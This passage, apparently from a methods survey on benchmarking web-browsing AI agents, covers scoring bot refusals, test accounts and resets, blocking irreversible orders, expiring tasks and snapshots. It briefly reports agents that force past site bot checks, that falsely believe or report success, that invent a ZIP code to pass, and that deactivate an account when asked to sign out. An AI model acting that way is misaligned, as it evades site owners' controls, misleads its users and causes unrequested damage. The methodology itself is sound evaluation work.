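Blocked tasks are worth separating from outdated ones because they need different remedies. An outdated task is wrong for everybody, and someone has to rewrite or retire it, while a blocked task may work on another network or next month. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent that works from screenshots, reports the two separately. Of its 100 live-site tasks, 13 had a reference answer that no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 were on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. When the cause is unclear, a person can open the same page in an ordinary browser on the same network. If the page loads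 and the task is still possible, the site probably refused the agent. If it doesn't load, a colleague on another network can check whether the page still exists.

Refusals also depend on how much traffic the evaluator sends. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that security checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address, so they ran one attempt at a time on each Online-Mind2Web site and waited two minutes before the next. If a team tests agent A in the morning and agent B in the afternoon, B may be refused more often only because it went second. Alternating the agents task by task spreads this effect evenly between them.

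### Three rules for refusals

An evaluator can count a refused task as a failure, retry it or exclude it. This choice can change an agent's score by more than the difference between two agents. For example, an agent might solve 60% of the tasks it can reach on a benchmark of 100 tasks, where 15 tasks are on sites that always refuse it and 10 are on sites that refuse half of its visits.

| Rule | Tasks reached | Tasks counted | Score |
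|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 80 | 100 | 48% |
| Retry up to five times, then count as failures | about 85 | 100 | 51% |
| Exclude refused tasks | 80 | 80 | 60% |

**Counting refusals as failures** measures what a user would get from this agent on this network, since an agent that can't open a shop's website can't do the shopping there. Of the eleven WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues reviewed, only three came with a stated policy on CAPTCHAs, and all three counted them as failures. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, describes a run that the judge also marked as a failure. The agent was supposed to apply for a flat through the property site Zillow, but it met a security check at every entry point. It then moved to another rental site and submitted nothing there either.

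This rule is unfair to agents that respect a site's restrictions. In the tests in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a browser agent built on Anthropic's Claude declined to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, often citing its safety guidelines, and the researchers recorded it as blocked. Under a count-as-failure rule, such an agent scores lower than one that forces its way in. (Safety tests have the reverse problem, because an agent that can't load a page can't do any harm there.)

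Retrying suits temporary problems. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a small web agent, allows up to five retries when a connection drops or a page times out. Each retry starts in a fresh browser, and a task that still can't finish counts as wrong. A block page that loads normally probably doesn't trigger a retry, because the agent reads it and stops, and completed runs are never repeated. This may be why all seven models in the study scored only 9% to 34% on property sites. The researchers blame the low scores on those sites' defences against bots.

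Emergence WebVoyager, the revised benchmark by Akkil and colleagues, has the most explicit rules:

- A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires.
- The evaluator may retry only when the failure clearly has an outside cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on the number of requests or a temporary outage.
- The evaluator may not retry after an error in the agent's reasoning, actions or navigation, or after a bug in its software.

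Akkil and colleagues argue that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own is unrealistic and ethically problematic. Their rules make comparisons depend much less on luck, but the results no longer describe an agent working alone, so a report should state how many times a person helped. The word "clearly" in their rules also leaves room for judgement. If an agent clicks wildly until the site limits its requests, it has arguably caused its own failure, and a retry would hide that failure.

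Excluding refused tasks comes closest to measuring the agent's ability, but it changes what the benchmark covers. If PARALLAX is a guide, the lost tasks will mostly involve shopping and travel. Exclusion can also bias comparisons if each team removes whatever its own agent couldn't reach. The agent in *Avenir-Web* (2026) scored 53.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and sites blocked 31 of the 300 tasks before it could act. Without those tasks its score would be about 60%, which is higher than the 58.3% the paper lists for OpenAI's Operator. But Operator's score still includes the tasks that sites blocked, so that comparison would favour Avenir-Web.

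Deciding on exclusions before seeing any results is safer. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that use computers, kept a task only if three reviewers independently agreed that it didn't need a live public service. That left 295 of 369 tasks. A team that needs live sites can't exclude them all, but it can visit every site from its own network beforehand, settle on one list of exclusions and apply it to all agents.

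*AgentHeal* (2026) tests how agents respond to refusals without depending on which barriers happen to appear. It replays recordings of 180 real barriers on 121 websites, including dead links and paywalled articles, identically for every agent. An agent succeeds if it finds the information in a legitimate copy without breaking the site's access policy. Going to another source can therefore be correct, whereas the ClawBench judge counted leaving Zillow against the agent.

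A benchmark on live sites can sensibly exclude the sites that consistently refuse agents, then retry temporary failures, and finally count the remaining refusals as failures. The report should state how many tasks fell into each group so that readers can recompute the score under a different rule. For example, if an agent has 48 successes and 20 refusals in 100 tasks, its score is 48% when refusals count as failures and 60% when they are excluded.

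### Should a test agent declare itself?

The main argument for declaring an agent is that site owners are entitled to know who is visiting and to turn software away. *Avenir-Web* takes this view. It rejects CAPTCHA-solving services and disguised headers, and accepts a lower score as a result, though it does take steps to avoid limits on repeated visits. A second argument is that developers will hide their agents if doing so earns higher benchmark scores.

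The best argument against having a test agent identify itself is that a test should reproduce the product. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how sites can recognise browsing agents, notes that many agents run on the software behind Chrome and send the same generic name as an ordinary browser, and that not all of them identify themselves. According to *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), some AI chatbots also fetch pages under a declared name and others under a generic one. A test version that announces itself may therefore meet refusals that the real product never meets. When PARALLAX's simple program used AI names on the university network, 61% of the refusals it met depended on the name alone.

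An agent that drives Chrome and identifies itself as Chrome accurately names its browser, but doesn't disclose that software is operating it. Identifying as Chrome doesn't guarantee access. Pham-Dinh and colleagues, who solved no CAPTCHAs, lost access to nine Online-Mind2Web sites even though they presented their agents as ordinary desktop Chrome.

How an agent should identify itself depends on whose it is. An evaluator testing a finished product should keep the identification the developer set and record it, because changing the name makes the agent a different visitor. Researchers who build their own agent have more freedom, but they should give it its own name. Borrowing a name like ChatGPT-User would be false and would trigger the refusals that sites reserve for imitators. In PARALLAX, 5.7% of sites refused the unknown bot, so an agent that honestly declares an unfamiliar name may be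 refused less often than the figure of one in five suggests. Sites behind Akamai would still refuse it often.

Agents are gaining better ways to identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests cryptographically and the site checks the signature against a registered key, so even a small research group could prove who it is without owning a block of network addresses. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a signature proves only who is responsible for the visitor, not that the visitor is an agent, since an ordinary script could use the same key. Chen and colleagues favour signed requests but have not yet tested whether sites refuse them less often. Until someone does, a team that needs many tasks on one site can ask the site's owner for permission. If the owner refuses, those tasks belong on the list of exclusions.

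## Accounts, login state and personal history

An agent that gets past a site's defences still sees only what an anonymous visitor sees. To reorder last month's groceries, cancel a subscription or stop a site from sharing data with advertisers, it has to log in. Once it has, the page also depends on what the site has stored about the account, so the evaluator has to control that too.

### Why most live benchmarks stay logged out

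WebVoyager's tasks run without a login, and *ClawBench* classes both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web as read-only. One reason for avoiding logins is that a logged-out visitor is easy to reset. A clean browser profile removes the previous run's cookies and usually the guest's shopping cart, but it doesn't clear account data, which sits on the site's servers. Another reason is that a logged-in agent can place real orders and send real messages.

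Staying logged out rules out most purchases, applications and changes to settings, as well as anything that depends on past orders. Even benchmarks that use accounts exclude some sites or tasks. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on privacy and security settings, excludes sites that require a second login step and sites, such as banks, that ask for a real identity. ClawBench excludes tasks with mandatory phone codes or identity checks. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a bank account.

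### How one run changes the next

Suppose the task is "Stop this site from sharing my activity with advertisers". The sharing switch starts on, and a change takes effect only after a click on "Save". Agent A flips the switch and clicks "Save". Agent B flips the switch but never clicks "Save", so it always fails when the switch starts on. Both agents use the same account.

| Order | Setting restored between runs? | Agent A | Agent B |
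|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | No | Pass | Pass |
| B, then A | No | Pass | Fail |
| Either | Yes | Pass | Fail |

If agent A goes first and turns sharing off, agent B finds the switch already off, reports that sharing is disabled, and passes without acting. The judge made no mistake, because B's report is true and the account is in the requested state, but B's test was easier than A's.

Leftover state can also lower a score. An agent that clicks the switch without checking its position would turn sharing back on and fail. The next agent would then start with the switch in its original position.

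Randomising the order doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a coin toss decided which agent went first on each task of this kind, B would pass about half of them despite being unable to do any. The evaluator has to restore the setting between runs to give both agents the same test.

### How WebSP-Eval sets and restores an account

WebSP-Eval has 138 tasks on 28 live sites, including Amazon, GitHub, Pinterest and Reddit. Typical tasks include refusing cookies, hiding part of a profile and signing out old sessions. For 62 of the tasks, which mostly involve switches and checkboxes, the agent gets the same instruction twice, once with the settings on and once with them off, for a total of 200 task instances.

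Creating a new account for every run would guarantee a consistent start, but Ramesh and colleagues rejected this because it doesn't scale. They tested eight models on all 200 instances with two wordings of each instruction, which is 3,200 runs before any repeats, and most instances need an account. They instead created one set of test accounts, built around a single Google account, and reset them before each run:

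1. The system opens a copy of a saved browser profile, which carries the Google login and the sites' default cookie settings.
2. If a site has logged the account out, the system replays a recording of a person logging in.
3. It replays a second recording to reach the setting, reads the switch's position, clicks only if the position is wrong, and checks the result.
4. The agent takes over the browser.

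One recording can set a switch to either position. The replay script finds the right button again by trying its stable identifiers first, then its label and the text around it, and finally its place in the page's element order. Recording and testing a sequence takes about two minutes, but a redesign can break it. Steam, a games shop, renamed a menu item during the experiments.

The researchers set the visibility of GitHub repositories through GitHub's official API, and they logged in from five browsers before a task about signing out old sessions. Settings with several options start on the least private or least secure one.

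The table shows each model's success rate when the instruction omits the setting's location, and how many of the 62 paired tasks the model solved from each starting position.

| Model | Success on all 200 instances | Solved from "on" | Solved from "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 51 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.0% | 41 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 37 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.0% | 35 | 27 |
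| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.0% | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 22 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 25 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 12 | 13 |

Most of the paired tasks involve turning something off, so starting from "off" often leaves the agent little or nothing to do. Several models still did worse from "off" because they clicked switches that were already in the right position. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine more tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5 when starting from "on", but the two models solved the same number when starting from "off". Each model had only one attempt per instance, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

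Ramesh and colleagues also read a sample of about 40 failed runs per model. After they removed 27 runs that the judge had wrongly failed, 288 remained, and one run could show several errors:

- In 157 runs, the agent didn't reach the right page or section.
- In 135, it took the wrong actions and believed that it had succeeded.
- In 94, it did the opposite of what the user asked, such as turning a setting on instead of off.
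- In 49, it completed only part of the task.
- In 16, it repeated the same actions without making progress.

Gemini 3 Pro actually made Agent B's mistake from the worked example when it switched off two options on Steam and didn't scroll down to "Save Changes".

Other errors can damage the account for later runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when asked to sign out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed a beginner's French lesson on Duolingo when asked to make the profile private. Resetting a single privacy setting would not undo either action.

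### Supplying a personal history

A new account has no history, but people often ask for "my usual" or for something they saw last week. Two benchmarks, Persona2Web and PersonaTrail, therefore give the agent a record of the user's past activity. The site itself has no such record, which keeps its own recommendations from affecting the results, but the benchmarks don't test whether an agent can find last month's order in the user's account.

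For *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) used a language model to invent 50 people and a year of searches, visits, purchases, bookings and reviews for each. The records imply each person's preferences without stating them. Each task comes in three versions. The clearest might ask for a female doctor near a named neighbourhood on the booking site Zocdoc. The next leaves out the website, and the vaguest asks for doctors of the user's preferred gender in their usual area, on their preferred site.

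The invented profile defines the correct answer. A judge model reviews the agent's actions and reasoning, and scores separately whether the agent identified the right site, applied the right preferences and completed the task. A run succeeds only if it gets full marks on all three. Reviewing the reasoning helps expose lucky guesses. For example, one agent filtered for products with at least four stars as though the user had always done so, but no record showed this.

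On the vaguest version, every agent scored 0% without the history and at most 13% with it. Much of the difficulty remained even when the instruction spelled everything out, with three of the stronger models averaging only 23.8%. These models, which include GPT-4.1 and o3, are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

*PersonaTrail* has more realistic histories, because a language-model agent produced them by browsing live sites. For each preference, such as a liking for mystery novels, the agent completed five to eight sessions that shared the preference but ended at different items. The benchmark has 2,524 queries for 200 invented users, of two kinds:

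| Query | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" | The right site, a page that fits the request, and the user's preference applied |
| Past visit | "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday" | The exact page from that visit |

Many books can satisfy the first query, but only one page satisfies the second. To keep the answers unambiguous, each user has one fixed preference for each kind of choice on a site, although real people like several genres and change their minds.

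The scoring rule for preferences also has a gap. The judge gives credit if either the final page or the agent's reasoning reflects the preference, and the test of whether the page fits ignores preferences. Read literally, these rules would pass an agent that noted that the user likes mysteries and then opened a romance on the right site.

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories of real Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. A language model turns each customer's purchases and reviews into a description and a checklist covering brand, price, other buyers' reviews, function, appearance, and delivery or seller. A judge model checks the agent's recommendations against the checklist. Although the purchases are real, the checklist is a model's guess at why the customer made them.

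### How much results vary between runs

The PersonaTrail researchers repeated part of their evaluation three times on live sites. They tested two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, with four ways of handling the user's history, including not using it at all. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs was at most 1.4 percentage points. The researchers' own memory system led every rival by at least 8.2 points in these runs, so ordinary variation between runs is very unlikely to explain its lead.

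That figure shouldn't serve as a general margin of error for live sites. Both models ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, and Gemini ran on only a quarter of the queries. The repeat runs didn't cover higher temperatures, logged-in accounts or the other four models in the study. They also don't show how scores drift as websites change, because the researchers repair or remove broken queries before each round of testing.

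A stable average can also hide unstable tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and an agent succeeds on 200 of them half the time, at random, while the other 300 always give the same result. The standard deviation of its score is

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, the same as PersonaTrail's maximum. Yet about 100 tasks would change from pass to fail or the reverse between two runs.

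Ramesh and colleagues found this kind of instability when they ran some of their tasks three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70% of them at least once but only 22% every time, so its result changed on 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced the discontinued Gemini 3 Pro, solved 90% at least once and 51% every time. Most of these tasks were ones the model had failed at first, and the models ran at temperature 1, so results would probably change on a smaller share of tasks across a whole benchmark. For someone who wants a privacy setting changed, success on every attempt matters more than the average success rate.

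### Purchases and applications that never go through

ClawBench tests tasks that would normally change something in the real world, such as buying skincare products or applying for a flat. It has 153 tasks on 144 live sites and blocks the last step:

1. A person does the task in a browser that records everything, and the researchers identify the request that would commit the order or application. A request is a message from the browser to the site.
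2. During the agent's run, software watches for a request with the same address, type and required fields.
3. When one appears, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
4. A judge model compares the contents and the rest of the run with the person's.

Earlier requests go through, so the agent still has to deal with the site's real forms, error messages and logins. The block worked on every human run that reached the final request. Across 1,224 agent runs, the researchers also examined 177,687 other requests of types that can change data. Of these, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "checkout", and none turned out to complete a purchase or have another irreversible effect. (This audit doesn't settle whether a test could harm other people, a question for the section on safety evaluations.)

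Each ClawBench run starts with a clean browser and a new email address, and the agent signs up if the site requires an account. Ramesh and colleagues rejected a similar approach. It is practical here because the agent handles registration and ClawBench excludes sites that require phone codes, but it makes registration part of the test. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, five got stuck at login or sign-up. A new account also has no order history, and ClawBench excludes changes to account settings that it can't control, so it complements WebSP-Eval more than it replaces it.

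A run can fail despite a blocked request, and it can pass without one. In one run, a draft order with no address triggered the block while the agent was still filling in the form, and the judge correctly failed it. The eight models passed 215 runs in total, but only 111 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 passes relied on other evidence. The rules allow a pass without a block in some cases, for example when an agent has done everything up to a demand for a phone number.

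The user's details also have to suit the site. ClawBench's invented user lives in Toronto, and one task asks for car insurance quotes from an American site that rejects Canadian postcodes. Qwen 3.5 entered a New York ZIP code and passed, although the quotes would have been useless to a real customer in Toronto.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Many failed runs stopped at the final confirmation. Evaluators who don't want to build a blocking system can have the agent stop before the irreversible step, as WebTailBench does (see the next section), but then they can't tell whether the agent would have submitted the correct details.

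### Running a test with accounts

An evaluator can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. **Create** a separate test account for each agent on each site, with an invented owner who lives where the site does business. Swap the accounts between agents halfway through, in case the site treats one account differently.
2. **Seed** the accounts with the settings, files and past activity that the tasks assume. For tasks about a switch, prepare both starting positions.
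3. **Check** the starting state in a freshly loaded page just before each run, and save a screenshot. If anything is wrong, correct it before the agent starts.
4. **Run** the agent with any irreversible final request blocked, and record whether it changed anything or found the work already done.
5. **Restore** the account after every task. First reload the page and save the final state for the judge, since reloading exposes changes that the agent forgot to save. Replace the account if the agent has closed or damaged it.
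6. **Randomise** the order of the agents separately for each task, and keep a record of the order.

The evaluator can use the recorded order of the runs to test whether the reset works. If an agent passes 40% of the tasks when it goes first and 55% when it goes later, and there are enough tasks to rule out chance, earlier runs are probably still affecting later ones. The evaluator can then compare the saved starting screenshots to look for what the reset missed. Some traces, such as recommendations based on earlier searches, may be impossible to erase from an account, in which case only a new account provides a clean start.

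## Keeping tasks valid as websites change

An evaluator can return a test account to its starting state before each run, but can't do the same for the website. Dates pass, gyms change their timetables and shops redesign their menus. Tasks in a live-web benchmark therefore become invalid even if nobody edits them, and someone has to decide which to repair, replace or drop.

### How a task goes out of date

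Four things can age, with different effects on the test:

| What ages | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A date passes | A WebVoyager task asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 | The booking calendar no longer accepts the dates |
| A fact changes | A gym moves its early-morning class | The task still works, but the answer key is wrong |
| A feature disappears | A shop removes its page for tracking rebates | No agent can finish the task |
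| The route changes | Steam renames a menu item | The result is the same, but the recorded steps no longer lead to it |

An evaluator can find past dates by searching the task texts and can find missing features by trying the tasks. Changed facts are harder to spot because the page loads normally and an agent that gives the right answer appears to fail.

A changed route matters most when scoring depends on the steps. Pan and colleagues give credit for reaching particular pages or controls, so a redesign can break their scoring even if the agent finishes the task. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would still work after the same redesign, although the new route might be longer or shorter.

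### How fast tasks expire

The two best-known measurements of how many tasks go out of date use Mind2Web, whose tasks date from 2023. Xue and colleagues drew 650 of these tasks at random and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference route. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *WebForge* that this took about two years. Pan and colleagues examined 780 tasks about a year after Mind2Web's release and found that 96 (12%) had completely expired.

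To compare the two, assume that the same share of the surviving tasks expires every year:

yearly rate = 1 − (share still valid)^(1/years)

For Xue and colleagues, this gives an annual rate of 1 − √0.53, or about 27%, still more than twice the 12% that Pan and colleagues found.

The definitions probably explain most of the difference. Before drawing their sample, Pan and colleagues removed every task that mentioned a specific date or time, which excluded the tasks most certain to expire. They also counted only tasks that no longer worked, whereas Xue and colleagues included tasks whose recorded route had changed.

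Pan and colleagues' later maintenance records follow 542 tasks they kept for three months, during which 7 expired and another 11 changed route. That is about 5% a year if only expired tasks count, and about 13% if changed routes count too. Including changed routes multiplies the rate by roughly two and a half, enough to account for the whole gap between 12% and 27%, though 18 tasks are a small basis for such a ratio.

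The rate at which tasks expire depends on the benchmark and can change from year to year, so neither yearly figure applies everywhere. A flight task with a fixed date stops working once that date passes, so a benchmark full of bookings loses many tasks in its first year and fewer later on. For a benchmark that contains no dates and judges only results, 12% is the more useful planning figure, which means replacing about 37 of 300 tasks in the first year.

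Someone reviving an old benchmark will probably have to discard unclear tasks as well as expired ones. Pan and colleagues dropped another 142 of their 780 tasks because they found the instructions ambiguous or couldn't clearly define the necessary steps, and they reworded 51.

### Questions whose answers don't change

One way to slow the decay is to ask only questions with lasting answers. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, did this for 214 tasks on the open web. They checked each task by hand, added a date where the question needed one, and later sorted the tasks by how long the answers should last:

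| Expected life of the answer | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, because the question names a period | 43.5% | Which Vanguard fund rose most between 2013 and 2023 |
| Several years | 15.4% | The nearest park to a museum that has a playground |
| About a year | 41.1% | A gym's class times |

The year has passed for the last group, so anyone using AssistantBench now should first recheck about 88 answers. Even when an answer never changes, an agent needs a page that shows it. If a finance site shows only the last ten years of prices, an agent can no longer use it to answer the question about 2013.

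This method limits which tasks a benchmark can cover. Yoran and colleagues had to leave out a question about whether any Billy Joel tickets under $100 were still available that year, even though people want agents to answer questions like this. Xue and colleagues add that requiring a fixed answer string rules out tasks that end in an action instead of an answer.

Models can also learn answers that stay the same for a long time. Without web access, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% on AssistantBench, twice the score of the best web agent built on the same model. Much of that gap arose because the agent often gave up, answering only 36% of the questions, while the model alone answered 90%. Both systems are long out of date, but the result shows that a model can score points on such a benchmark from memory.

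Akkil and colleagues found a similar weakness in WebVoyager, where they judged that about 15% of the tasks were questions about well-known facts that a model could recall or find with a simple search. One of their new tasks is to find the target for next-quarter earnings per share in Adobe's earnings release for the last quarter of 2023. That answer is just as permanent, but a model is much less likely to have memorised it.

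### Dates filled in at run time

More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates that have passed. Teams that reuse the benchmark have usually moved these dates by hand, and many don't explain how. One team added eight months to every date.

Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with placeholders that a script fills in when the evaluation starts. This is the check-in date for the Bali hotel:

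```
[@eval:(now() + timedelta(days=20)).strftime('%B %d %Y')]
```

The script sets the check-in date 20 days after the current date and the check-out date 24 days after it, writing each as a month, day and year. If run on April 30, 2025, it generates a task to find a hotel from May 20, 2025 to May 24, 2025.

The evaluator should fill in the placeholders once, save the finished tasks and give the same text to every agent. If the evaluator fills in the dates separately for each run, an agent tested three days after another has to book a stay that starts three days later.

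Date placeholders rule out storing prices in the answer key, and they work only for services that repeat. If a task asks for a concert on a tour that has ended, changing the number of days in the placeholder will not fix it.

Specifying a clock time has the same effect for tasks about the present moment, such as the earlier search for locksmiths "open now". That task may have many correct answers at noon and perhaps none at 3 AM. Asking for locksmiths open at 10 AM removes this difference, but the answer can still change if a locksmith changes its hours.

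### What moving a date changes

A new date can make a task harder or easier, even if the rest of the wording stays the same. The team behind *Fara-7B* re-dated 50 WebVoyager tasks by hand, including the one about Bali, so that task now exists in at least three versions:

| Version | Stay | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| Original WebVoyager | 1–4 January 2024 | Monday to Wednesday |
| *Fara-7B* | 1–4 January 2026 | Thursday to Saturday |
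| Akkil and colleagues, filled in on 30 April 2025 | 20–24 May 2025 | Tuesday to Friday |

The *Fara-7B* version keeps the season and length of the stay but moves the stay to a weekend. The template moves the stay out of the New Year holiday and adds a night. Any of these changes could affect which hotels have rooms, and therefore how many results an agent must check to find one with the right facilities.

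A task's wording can also conflict with the weekdays of its dates. Another WebVoyager task asks for a Paris hotel for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", although 3 March 2024 was a Sunday. If a template added a fixed number of days to the run date, "weekend" would usually be wrong, so the script has to find the next suitable Friday or Saturday. Moving a date by a whole number of weeks preserves the weekday but can lose a holiday. For example, 105 weeks after 1 January 2024 is 5 January 2026, which is also a Monday but an ordinary working day in many countries.

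Availability depends on how far ahead the date is. A room for tomorrow may have sold out, while a restaurant that takes bookings only a month ahead won't accept one for eight months from now. Many tasks in WebTailBench, the benchmark released with *Fara-7B*, therefore include an instruction to report if a booking isn't possible, and a correct report earns full credit. This keeps the task valid, but an agent that finds no flights has less to do than one that must compare several and choose.

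The distance to the date also determines how many times an agent must click through a calendar, as in the earlier example of a Chicago hotel. Always setting the date 20 days ahead nearly removes this variation between runs. A run on the 5th needs a date in the same month, and a run on the 30th usually needs one click to reach the next month. The distance doesn't matter on sites where the agent types the date.

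### Scheduled checks and refreshes

Relative dates don't help when a site removes a feature or a business closes, so someone has to check the tasks regularly. Pan and colleagues automated part of this by recording how a person completed each task. Their software replays the recordings on a schedule and reports any that no longer work. A person then decides whether to repair the task or delete it.

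Over three months, 18 tasks needed attention, and each took about half as much human work as writing the original annotation. At that pace, a year's repairs would take as much work as annotating 36 new tasks, or about 7% of the original effort, plus the time spent on routine checks. Replaying a recording can miss a changed fact, because the replay still succeeds if it reaches the right page, even when the price on that page has changed.

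WebTailBench's 609 tasks were designed to stay valid until at least the end of November 2025. They cover 11 categories, including flights, hotels, restaurants, event tickets, property and job applications. Tasks involving flights, hotels and tickets go out of date fastest. Others become invalid when a restaurant closes, a shop discontinues a product or an employer stops hiring.

For version 1.5, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) refreshed 270 tasks (44% of the benchmark). They tested models on live sites in April and May 2026, about half a year after the original expiry date. Some edits only clarified the wording, so the 44% isn't a pure expiry rate. Still, it suggests that a benchmark built around bookings needs far more upkeep than the 12% a year that Pan and colleagues measured after removing dated tasks.

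### WebTailBench's stopping rule

Version 1.5 also changed what counts as success. Many WebTailBench tasks involve buying or booking something but don't supply the name, address or payment details that the site requires. Awadallah and colleagues use the term "critical point" for the moment when an agent should stop and consult the user, before it gives out personal information or does something it can't undo.

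The original judge marked agents down for stopping at a page that asked for the customer's details, even if the only way to continue was to make those details up. For example, an agent booking an outdoor table at a restaurant in Tallahassee might find the restaurant, pick a suitable evening and reach a form that asks for a phone number it wasn't given. It could score higher by inventing a number than by stopping.

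Under the new rule, stopping there counts as success if the agent lacks information it needs to finish legitimately. The judge also gives two scores. Process success means the agent took the right steps up to the critical point, and outcome success means the final state is correct as well.

The Fara-1.5 models normally ask the user a question at a critical point, but an automated test has no user. The harness therefore sends a fixed reply telling the model to continue without making anything up or crossing the critical point. This makes it hard for the judge to distinguish an agent that lacked information from one that gave up early.

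### Automatic repair

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) updates the dates in its tasks automatically. Its 152 tasks run on six mock sites that the researchers control, including a hotel search and a railway ticket office. Before a run, the software finds the earliest date in the task's success conditions. If that date has passed, the software moves all the dates forward by the same number of days, so that the earliest falls on or after the current day, and changes the dates in the instruction to match.

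One task asks for a hotel in Zurich for 15–20 September 2026. In a run on 5 December 2026, the smallest shift that works is 81 days, which moves the stay to 5–10 December. The stay is still five nights long, and the instruction and the answer key agree because the software changed both.

Even this repair can slightly change the task's difficulty. If the calendar opens on the current month, an agent has to click forward to September when it runs the task in August, but doesn't have to click forward when it runs the repaired task in December.

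On a live site, software can rewrite the dates in the instruction just as easily, but it can't know whether the hotel has a room on the new dates or what it costs. Emelyanov and colleagues avoid this problem by owning the sites, so the price of their method is building those sites and giving up the changing content of the real web. (They can also swap one kind of date picker for another to imitate a redesign.)

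### Why a refreshed benchmark is a new version

Awadallah and colleagues tested some older systems on WebTailBench 1.5, so readers can compare these systems' scores with the original ones. GPT-5 and o3 worked from screenshots with numbered page elements.

| Model | Original success (%) | Version 1.5, process (%) | Version 1.5, outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 45.1 |
| o3 | 52.7 | 69.5 | 35.0 |
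| Fara-7B | 38.4 | 48.8 | 24.1 |
| Fara1.5-9B | not tested | 64.5 | 32.3 |

The new model leads Fara-7B by 8.2 points when both are tested on the same version. Comparing the new model's 32.3% with Fara-7B's original 38.4%, which came from a different version, would wrongly suggest that the new model is worse.

The outcome scores of the three older systems are 14 to 18 points lower than they were originally, even though the new stopping rule is more lenient. Stricter judging or harder tasks must have outweighed the rule's effect, but the team changed all three at once, so the scores don't separate their effects. A team planning a refresh could find out how much each contributed by also having the old judge score the new runs.

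Unofficial edits create new versions too, usually without a new name. Different teams have removed 3, 8, 48 or 55 tasks from WebVoyager. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, called their 55 tasks impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many were only difficult. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also dropped 55, apparently the same ones, as outdated and not fixable by changing the dates. An agent that solves 80% of the remaining 588 tasks would score 73% on all 643 if it failed the other 55. Another team, Skyvern, kept a recipe task but lowered the required rating from five stars to 4.5, which made a suitable recipe much easier to find.

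Xue and colleagues promise to replace invalid tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty, which they measure by the number of steps a person needs. This keeps the benchmark at 300 tasks, but two eight-step tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Akkil and colleagues would rather formally remove an invalid task and recalculate every earlier score without it.

Recalculating an old score on only the tasks that are still valid can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A solved 180 of 300 tasks in January, or 60%. By June, 30 tasks have expired, including 9 that A had solved. Agent B now solves 167 of the remaining 270, or 61.9%. That is higher than A's published 60%, but A had solved 171 of the same 270 tasks, or 63.3%. Other teams can make this correction only if the team that tested A published its result for each task.

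Results from January and June aren't fully comparable even when the tasks are identical, because sites may have changed in ways that make a task easier or harder without making it impossible. Liu and colleagues therefore ran all their own models within the same period, and warn that the scores they quote from other papers come from different test conditions. Agents can be compared most closely when they all attempt each task within a few hours of one another, before the site has had much time to change.

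A team that publishes a new version should number it, list every changed task and keep the old wording. It should also run at least one earlier agent on the new version, as Awadallah and colleagues did with Fara-7B, so that readers can connect the old scores to the new ones. The team should do this soon after the refresh, because developers retire models and the earlier agent may not be available by the next refresh.

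## Choosing between live sites, snapshots and replicas

Someone has to keep repairing live-web tasks as the sites change. An evaluator can avoid most of that work by saving snapshots of the pages or building a replica of the site. This makes results easier to repeat, but whoever saves or builds the site also chooses which visitor's version of it the agent sees, often without meaning to.

### How a snapshot works

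Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) built WebArxiv, a benchmark of 510 tasks on a saved copy of arXiv, the website where researchers post papers. They made and used the copy in four steps:

1. They opened the pages in one version of Chrome at one screen size. For each page they saved the HTML, a full-length screenshot and the accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's links, buttons and headings.
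2. Starting from arXiv's category pages, a crawler followed links and saved each page along with its stylesheets and scripts.
3. During a test, a browser with the same rendering engine displays the saved files, cut off from the live site.
4. Each task comes in a package with its saved pages and a record of how a person solved it.

arXiv suits this method unusually well. Its server builds the main pages, so they look right without scripts, and the site hardly personalises anything. A shop or an airline is much harder to save because a snapshot has no server behind it. An agent that types a search gets results only if somebody saved the results page for that search, and it can't place an order at all.

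*Mind2Web* avoids this problem by giving the agent one saved page at a time and comparing its next action with the one a worker took. This needs no server, but an agent loses points for taking a different route, even an equally good one.

### A snapshot keeps one visitor's view

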